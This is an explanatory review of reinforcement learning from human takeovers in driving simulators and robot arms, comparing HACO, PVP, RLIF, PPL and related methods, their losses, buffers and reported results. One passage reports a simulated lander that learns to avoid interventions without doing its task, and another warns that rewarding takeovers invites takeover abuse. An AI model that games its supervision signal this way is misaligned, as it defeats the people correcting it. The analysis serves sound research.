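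The −1 hardly spreads to earlier steps. Each update uses the value of the best action in the next state, and in a takeover state that is the person's action, with a value near +1. A step that leads straight into a takeover can therefore get a value of 0.99, while one that leads to a long stretch of uneventful driving gets less. Some of the −1 may still spread early in training, before the learner prefers the person's action. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe a case where this could matter, in which a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the braking is a poor lesson because the car should have avoided the situation. HACO's separate takeover cost does spread back to the steps before a takeover, but PVP has no equivalent.

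In practice PVP's learners drove well, probably in part because Peng and colleagues advised participants to drive the first one or two episodes entirely themselves. Driving full episodes puts +1 labels on ordinary driving as well as on rescues.

### Why the labels keep values bounded

Expanding the squares in the label term shows how close PVP is to HACO:

$$(Q_h-1)^2 + (Q_n+1)^2 = 2(Q_n - Q_h) + Q_h^2 + Q_n^2 + 2$$

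$Q_h$ and $Q_n$ are the values of the person's action and the rejected one. The first term on the right is twice HACO's conservative term. The two squares penalize large values, and the constant 2 has no effect on training.

The penalty keeps extreme values from lowering the loss. With $Q_h = 1$ and $Q_n = -1$, HACO's term is −2 and PVP's label loss is 0, its minimum. With $Q_h = 10$ and $Q_n = -10$, HACO's term falls to −20, an improvement, while PVP's loss rises to 162. HACO's temporal-difference error slows this growth somewhat but sets no upper limit. Peng and colleagues argue that, without a limit, training keeps reinforcing a person's most extreme actions, such as pushing a gamepad stick all the way, and the learner quickly picks them up. When they trained PVP with the plain conservative loss, the values grew much larger, and the executed actions became hard to distinguish from the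 learner's proposals by value.

PVP does not adjust for late takeovers. If the learner proposes the same action the person takes, PVP labels that action as both approved and rejected, and the best-fitting value is 0, midway between the two labels. A late takeover can therefore lower the value of a correct action, but only to 0. In HACO, the conservative term cancels out when the two actions are identical.

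### Balanced buffers and a steady learner

As the learner improves, takeovers become rare, and the few new ones tend to come from the hardest situations. HACO stores all steps together and samples them uniformly, so if 1,000 of 20,000 stored steps come from takeovers, a batch of 100 contains about five of them. PVP stores takeover steps separately and draws half of every batch from them, so a batch of 100 contains 50. Peng and colleagues introduced this balanced sampling because some learners forgot how to pull away at the start of an episode, even after several demonstrations. Pulling away takes only a moment, so the demonstrations made up a tiny share of the data.

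PVP's learner is also deterministic, so it always chooses the same action in the same state. HACO's learner samples its actions from a distribution, and participants found the resulting jitter tiring to watch and correct. With a deterministic learner, Peng and colleagues can state a simpler bound than EGPO's on undesired actions in training, $(\kappa + \epsilon\psi)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\kappa$ is the rate of missed takeovers and $\psi$ is the share of steps the person drives. This bound resembles the repaired HACO bound, and $\kappa$ is just as hard to know beforehand.

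Most of the tests of PVP's parts took place in CARLA, another driving simulator, where the learner received a bird's-eye image of the road.

| Version of PVP | Success rate | Steps driven by the person |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73% | 6,600 |
| With a task reward added | 47% | 4,400 |
| Without balanced buffers | 33% | 2,800 |
| Without the learner's own driving data | 33% | 4,200 |
| With the plain conservative loss | 27% | 8,000 |
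| With a stochastic learner | 20% | 12,300 |

Every change made the results worse, but the ranking of the changes is unreliable. Only the full method has a reported spread between runs. The variants' success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 test drives each, so 27 and 33 percent may differ by a single drive. The version without balanced buffers also had less than half as much human driving as the full method, which could explain part of its deficit. The stochastic learner's result is harder to explain this way, because it did worst with the most human help. But randomness isn't always harmful, since HACO's success rate in CARLA fell from 40 to 20 percent when Peng and colleagues made its learner deterministic.

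They suggest that the task reward failed to help because it may not match what people want, but a mismatch of scale seems at least as likely. The reward gives about one point per metre, so a car at 30 km/h earns around 0.8 points per step. Over a long drive, the discounted value is about 80, while the labels set the value of a good action at 1. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, had a related difficulty when combining PVP with a reward on a real robot arm. To reduce the distortion, they cut the label for the person's action to 0.1 and applied it only to the first step of each takeover.

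### Can a takeover serve as a reward?

Peng and colleagues explain why they fit values directly instead of having an ordinary algorithm learn from a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the rejected ones. Temporal-difference learning needs to know which state followed an action, but the car never executed the rejected action, and trying it afterwards could be dangerous. That leaves only the +1, which encourages takeover abuse. In their preliminary experiment with such a reward, the learner acquired no useful behavior however much the person helped.

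If PVP's +1 were a reward for each step of a takeover, it would add up. A 20-step takeover would be worth about 18 points after discounting, and one that never ended would be worth 100, while a learner that drove perfectly alone would earn 0. PVP instead uses +1 as a value, which doesn't accumulate, so a long takeover is worth no more than a short one. Fitting a value of −1 to the rejected action also requires no next state.

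HACO's takeover cost has the problem that Peng and colleagues describe. It penalizes the action the learner proposed, but the stored next state results from the person's action. $Q^{int}$ therefore underestimates the danger of a proposed action whenever the person successfully intervenes.

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) avoids both difficulties. Luo and colleagues give a reward of −1 to the last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step. The learner's action on that last step was executed, so the next state is known. The steps the person drives get a reward of 0, so the learner gains nothing by provoking a takeover. An action four steps earlier that reliably leads to the same takeover gets a value of about −0.96, so RLIF also discourages the actions that lead up to a takeover. Luo and colleagues do not discuss PVP, but their method shows that Peng and colleagues'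 objection does not rule out using takeovers as a reward. The objection holds against rewarding the person's actions and punishing the learner's unexecuted ones.

In exchange, RLIF gets fewer labels from each takeover. A 20-step takeover gives PVP 20 rejected proposals to label but gives RLIF only one penalty. RLIF also doesn't treat the person's actions as correct. Luo and colleagues consider this an advantage over HACO, which they say assumes an optimal expert. PVP makes a similar assumption.

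Their experiments support this when the supervisor judges well. In a simulated task, a robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position. With a supervisor that itself succeeded only about 10 percent of the time, RLIF reached 64 percent success and HG-DAgger 29 percent. This supervisor did the task badly but could recognize mistakes, because it used a separate value estimate to decide when to step in. When takeovers came at random, RLIF's average over three supervisors fell from 78 to 35 percent, below HG-DAgger's 54. With a real person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 test trials. All of these runs started with some recorded demonstrations, so takeovers were not the only source of information.

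A learner can also avoid takeovers without doing the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) used RLIF to train a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor that stepped in only when the lander descended too fast near the ground. The lander learned to stay away from the ground. RLIF also did worse when they delayed the takeovers. Their supervisors were programs that stopped the episode without demonstrating anything, which makes learning harder than when a person takes over and shows how to drive. A person supervising a car would also presumably take over if it stayed parked. Still, the lander's behavior resembles that of HACO's learner under a constant cost, which stayed at its starting point.

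One remedy is to restore some of the reward. Zhang and colleagues keep the −1 before each takeover and add 10 points for completing the task. Pronovost and colleagues instead keep the learner close to an earlier policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task.

Zhou's group has since found another way around the missing next state, which is to predict it. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a model forecasts where the car will go if it holds the learner's proposed action, and the person sees this path on the screen. If the person takes over, the program assumes that the person's action $a_h$ is better than the learner's action $a_n$ both now and in the next $L$ predicted states. It then trains the policy directly, without a value function, by minimizing

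$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi_n(a_h|\tilde{s}) - \beta \log \pi_n(a_n|\tilde{s})\right)$$

for each predicted state $\tilde{s}$, along with a standard loss for copying the person's actions. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the person's action becomes more probable relative to the learner's. This teaches the learner about dangerous states that the car never had to enter. But $a_h$ was the person's response to the current state, and the further ahead the program applies it, the less likely it is to be right. Cai and colleagues therefore have to choose an $L$ long enough to reach the danger and short enough that the person's correction still makes sense there.

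## How much human effort do the methods need, and do the results hold up?

In HACO's original experiments, training each learner took about 50 minutes of one person's time. Li and colleagues sat a supervisor at a steering wheel with pedals, and the supervisor pressed a paddle to take over the car. Training lasted 30,000 steps, and the supervisor drove for 8,316 of them, or about 14 minutes. Over three runs, the trained learners reached their destination in 83 percent of test episodes on new roads.

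The same researchers recorded an hour of skilled human driving, which had a 98 percent success rate, and trained other learners on the recordings. Behavior cloning reached a success rate of 1 percent and conservative Q-learning 11 percent. The learner trained with a few minutes of human corrections did far better than both. IWR also outperformed those two methods, at 64 percent in a single run, but it needed 30,000 recorded steps before the takeovers began.

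Human data usage counts only the steps in which the person drives. It leaves out the other 36 minutes, when HACO's supervisor had to watch the screen and be ready to react.

The group later repeated the comparison with other devices and training lengths. All the results below involve human supervisors and new MetaDrive roads.

| Source | Method | Device | Steps | Human data usage | Runs | Success rate |
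|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | HACO | Wheel | 30,000 | 8,316 | 3 | 83% |
| Peng and colleagues | HACO | Wheel | 40,000 | 21,200 | 1* | 36% |
| | PVP | Wheel | 40,000 | 10,300 | 1* | 81% |
| | HACO | Gamepad | 40,000 | 28,400 | 1* | 0% |
| | PVP | Gamepad | 40,000 | 7,400 | 1* | 92% |
| | HACO | Keyboard | 40,000 | 19,200 | 1* | 14% |
| | PVP | Keyboard | 40,000 | 14,600 | Several | 86% |
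| Cai and colleagues | HACO | Gamepad | 10,000 | 6,300 | 5 | 11% |
| | PVP | Gamepad | 10,000 | 4,900 | 5 | 46% |
| | PPL | Gamepad | 10,000 | 2,900 | 5 | 76% |

\* Apparently a single run, because the result has no reported spread.

PPL is Predictive Preference Learning, the group's 2025 method that applies a correction to predicted future states.

### Why did HACO's success rate fall?

With a keyboard, HACO reached only 14 percent, although it had a third more steps than in 2022 and more than twice as much human driving. Peng and colleagues point to the control device, because HACO's unbounded values reinforce extreme actions. These are most common with a gamepad, less common with a keyboard, which changes the steering in small increments, and least common with a wheel. In their experiments, HACO scored higher with the devices that produce fewer extreme actions: 36 percent with the wheel,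 14 with the keyboard and 0 with the gamepad.

But this doesn't explain the drop from 83 to 36 percent, because both results come from runs with a steering wheel. Peng and colleagues don't discuss that gap. Part of the cause may be their version of HACO, which learned from batches of 128 stored steps instead of 1,024, with three times the learning rate. They also list one setting of the conservative term as 1 instead of 10. The supervisor may matter too. The person drove 53 percent of the time in the later wheel run, against 28 percent in 2022. HACO had already done much worse in one trial with longer, less frequent takeovers. A single run can also go badly by chance. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

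HACO's 11 percent in the PPL experiments is less surprising because it trained for only 10,000 steps, a third of its original number. With the same number of steps and a trained program as the supervisor, it reached 36 percent. A program doesn't jam a gamepad stick against its edge, so this result gives some support to the device explanation. However, the program also differs from a person in when it takes over.

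PVP's gamepad score also fell, from 92 to 46 percent, with a quarter of the training. Another difference is that Peng and colleagues tested each learner at many points during training and reported its best result. Because the scores are noisy, this makes a method look better than it is, but it applied to both HACO and PVP in their experiments.

Only one person supervised each run, so some of the difference between two methods may come from differences between the supervisors. Still, PVP beat HACO with all three devices, in two papers, and with a program as the supervisor. It seems fairly safe to conclude that PVP is better under these conditions. How much better is far less certain, because nobody has reproduced HACO's original 83 percent in these comparisons.

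### How much safer was training?

HACO had about 30 safety violations during training. The reinforcement learning methods that Li and colleagues compared it with each trained for a million steps and had between 1,840 and 24,340 violations.

Much of this gap comes from the length of training. HACO had about 1.0 violation per 1,000 steps, and the safest of the other methods, SAC-Lagrangian, had 1.8. PVP with a keyboard had 77 violations in 40,000 steps, or 1.9 per 1,000, which is no better than SAC-Lagrangian. These averages somewhat favor ordinary reinforcement learning, since its learners presumably crash most at the start, and HACO and PVP train only briefly. The total also matters more than the rate to anyone who has to repair the car. But the figures don't show that a supervised car is sixty times safer at any given moment.

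The person's own driving limits safety, because a supervisor who controls the car poorly can't protect it well. When someone drove with a keyboard for 30,000 steps and no learner was involved, there were 39 violations, or 1.3 per 1,000 steps. With a steering wheel, PVP's whole training run had only 12, or 0.3 per 1,000.

Human caution also carries over to the learner. Li and colleagues report that HACO's learners drove slowly and often gave way at intersections, because supervisors usually slowed down to get the car out of trouble.

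### Results in CARLA and Grand Theft Auto V

In the CARLA simulator, HACO trained for 8,000 steps in one town and then reached a success rate of only 35 percent in another. The standard algorithm PPO reached the same rate after 500,000 steps, with nearly seven times as many violations in the test.

PVP's CARLA experiment ran for 24,000 steps, with human control through a steering wheel. PVP reached 73 percent success, IWR 60, HG-DAgger 47 and HACO 40. Each score appears to come from about 15 test drives, which would put IWR only two drives behind PVP. Peng and colleagues trained and tested in the same town, so the result is little evidence of performance on new roads. PPO scored 0 percent after a million steps in this experiment, but 35 percent after half as many steps in HACO's CARLA experiment. The two tasks must differ considerably, so their scores are not comparable.

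In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive in 16 minutes and 20,000 steps. A person drove for 1,200 of those steps, or about 40 seconds at the game's 30 steps per second. TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm that PVP builds on, needed 300,000 steps to do about as well. The learner received distance readings instead of the game's images, and the experiment had only two training scenes and one test scene.

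### What the participants thought

Peng and colleagues asked five participants to rate four methods from 1 to 5 on how well the learner complied with their intentions, how well it performed, and how stressful it was to train. A higher stress score means less stress. The participants were all students aged 20 to 30 with a driving licence and video game experience, and each had practised until they completed at least ten successful episodes.

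| Method | Compliance | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

HACO was the most tiring to supervise, which fits participants' complaints about jittery steering. PVP scored best on every rating, but its lead over IWR on stress is smaller than the spread between participants. The study had only five participants, of similar age and experience, so it can show that a method is unpleasant to use but little else.

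The experiments also provide little evidence about fatigue. None lasted more than an hour, and participants rested at least three hours afterwards. A safety driver who watches a mostly competent car all day faces a different problem, because attention tends to drift when nothing happens.

### Getting more out of each correction

PPL reduces human effort by showing a predicted path on the screen, which helps the person anticipate trouble, and by getting more training data from each correction. The path covers the next 10 steps, or one second, and the person decides whether to take over for that second.

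With $L = 4$ predicted states, each human step gives five comparisons between the person's action and the learner's, so 2,900 steps give 14,500. Training adds the preference loss on these comparisons to the loss that trains the learner to copy the person's actions. Cai and colleagues set $\beta$, the strength of the preference, to 0.1, so the preference term changes slowly. It is 0.69 when the learner assigns both actions equal probability, and falls only to 0.49 when the learner makes the person's action 100 times as likely.

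The method needs both copying and preferences. With a program as the supervisor, the full method reached 81 percent success after 10,000 steps, compared with 42 percent for copying alone and 4 percent for preferences alone. Preferences alone did worst because, without the copying term, nothing keeps the learner close to what the supervisor did.

Cai and colleagues express the compromise in choosing $L$ as a bound on how much less reward the learner earns than the person:

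$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) = O\left(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, and $\epsilon$ is the error left after training on the comparisons. The term $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the states in the comparisons differ from those the learner visits when it drives alone. Looking further ahead, with a larger $L$, reduces this difference because the data then include more of the states the learner is heading for. The term $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how often the recorded preference is wrong. It grows with $L$ because a sharp left turn that is correct now may be wrong half a second later. In MetaDrive, success peaked at $L = 4$, or 0.4 seconds, and then declined. A simulated robot task, fitting a metal ring over a peg, used $L = 6$, so the best value depends on the task.

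With human supervisors, PPL reached 76 percent success in 12 minutes, but the comparison with other methods can't separate the effect of its learning rule from the effect of displaying the predicted path. Tests with a program as the supervisor compare the methods more fairly, because the program followed the same takeover rule for each one. PPL still did better in those tests, reaching 80 percent success after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 56 percent after 10,000.

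The forecasts in the main experiments came from running the simulator forward, which is impossible on a real road. Using a simple formula for the car's motion instead, and assuming that all other traffic stood still, lowered success only from 81 to 78 percent. Other cars don't move far enough in such a short time to matter much.

### Letting the learner ask for help

A supervisor using PPL still has to watch throughout. In 2025 Cai, Peng and Zhou also proposed the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, a "robot-gated" method in which the learner decides when to request a takeover. If the requests come at the right moments, the supervisor can do something else in between.

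The drawback is that the person's safety now depends on the learner recognising danger. In their work on PVP, Peng and colleagues had objected to such methods because someone in a car that trains this way doesn't fully control it and is exposed to its unexpected behaviour. A learner can be confident but wrong, in which case it won't request help. In the PPL paper, Cai and colleagues also list the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism among the methods that still require continuous monitoring, so it may save less human attention than the idea suggests.

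Cai and colleagues' human experiments include an older request-based method, Thrifty-DAgger. It nearly matched PVP's success rate (45 percent versus 46) with 3,200 steps of human driving instead of 4,900. They don't report how many collisions each method had during this training, so it's unknown whether the reduction in human driving made training less safe.

Xue, An and Yan counted collisions in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*. Their method, AGSA, trains a separate program to decide when to call the person. After each call, the person judges whether it was necessary, drives for a few steps, and rates this stretch against the previous one. The learner receives a penalty of −1 for its last action before each call, much as in RLIF, and doesn't copy the person. Xue had earlier worked with Zhou on MetaDrive and TS2C, so the test is not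 wholly independent.

The participants were students with little or no experience of MetaDrive, and the researchers added random control delays to imitate driving over a network. After 20,000 steps with a keyboard, AGSA reached a success rate of 40 percent, compared with 19 percent for RLIF and 17 percent for PVP. AGSA needed the person for 7,900 steps, while PVP's supervisor had to watch or drive for all 20,000. AGSA also had fewer violations in training, 51 against 64, and participants found it less stressful. Letting the program call for help therefore didn't make training more dangerous in this test, although delayed controls particularly disadvantage a supervisor who must react in time. A weakness of AGSA's design is that the person gives feedback only after a call, so they can't correct the program when it misses a danger.

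PVP's 17 percent probably depended partly on who supervised the training. Practised participants had trained it to 46 percent in half as many steps. Their gamepad can't explain much of the difference, because PVP did almost as well with a keyboard in its own paper. Inexperience and delay are more likely causes, although the two teams' versions of PVP may also differ.

### How good are people's corrections?

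Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP assumes people's corrections are right, and they cite an appendix as showing that poor human behavior damages learning. The appendix contains only the bound on undesired actions during training, with no experiment. The bound grows with the person's error rate, but it applies only to driving while the person and the learner share control, not to what the learner learns from bad examples.

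In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured how good such corrections are by comparing them with the actions of a well-trained program. Eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks and provided about 40,000 steps of corrections. Reaching the goal would take about 3.2 times as long after a typical corrective action as after the program's choice, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary human demonstrations. Thirty percent of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before.

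Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of cases. By that standard, PVP would swap its +1 and −1 labels in at least 30 percent of cases. This probably overstates the problem for driving. The program's estimates may undervalue a sound strategy that differs from its own, and steering around a stationary truck is probably easier to judge than lining up a gripper. But the labels are still noisier than PVP assumes.

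Progress had usually stalled over the steps before a takeover, while the quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. People were therefore not reacting to one bad action. This fits poorly with HACO, which applies its takeover cost to the action at the moment of the takeover.

Teegavarapu and colleagues draw a different conclusion from this than Zhou's group. Their method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a suggestion. It gives the person's actions a small bonus but keeps a reward for completing the task, so the learner can eventually find better ones. A second value network, trained without the bonus, supplies the values of later states, which keeps the bonus from spreading back to the mistakes that led to the takeover. In tests with four human supervisors and two simulated tasks, Q-OIL outperformed HG-DAgger and RLIF, but it was not compared with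 PVP.

Their study also casts some doubt on tests that use a program in place of a person, because the ranking of methods changed with the program's rule for taking over. Cai and colleagues' results hold up well on this point. They tested seven takeover and request methods with both people and a program, and the two rankings differed only in the order of HACO and IWR, which took fifth and sixth place.

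### Tests on physical robots

None of the driving results above involved a real vehicle. Cai and colleagues tested PPL only in simulation and say its safety on real robots is an open question. Peng and colleagues write on a conference poster that PVP can train a high-level controller for a legged robot, but they give no results. Peng, Liu and Zhou address physical robots in a separate paper, *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*.

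Outside the group, the evidence comes mainly from robot arms. Teegavarapu and colleagues used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained robot controller on two tasks that require two arms. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while a simpler combination of copying and reinforcement learning never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the simpler method. The person controlled the robot for 18 percent of training on the first task and 11 percent on the second, compared with about 25 percent on both for the simpler method. These robots started from human demonstrations and received a reward for success, neither of which HACO or PVP uses. Unlike a car in traffic, a robot arm at a table can also stop at any moment.
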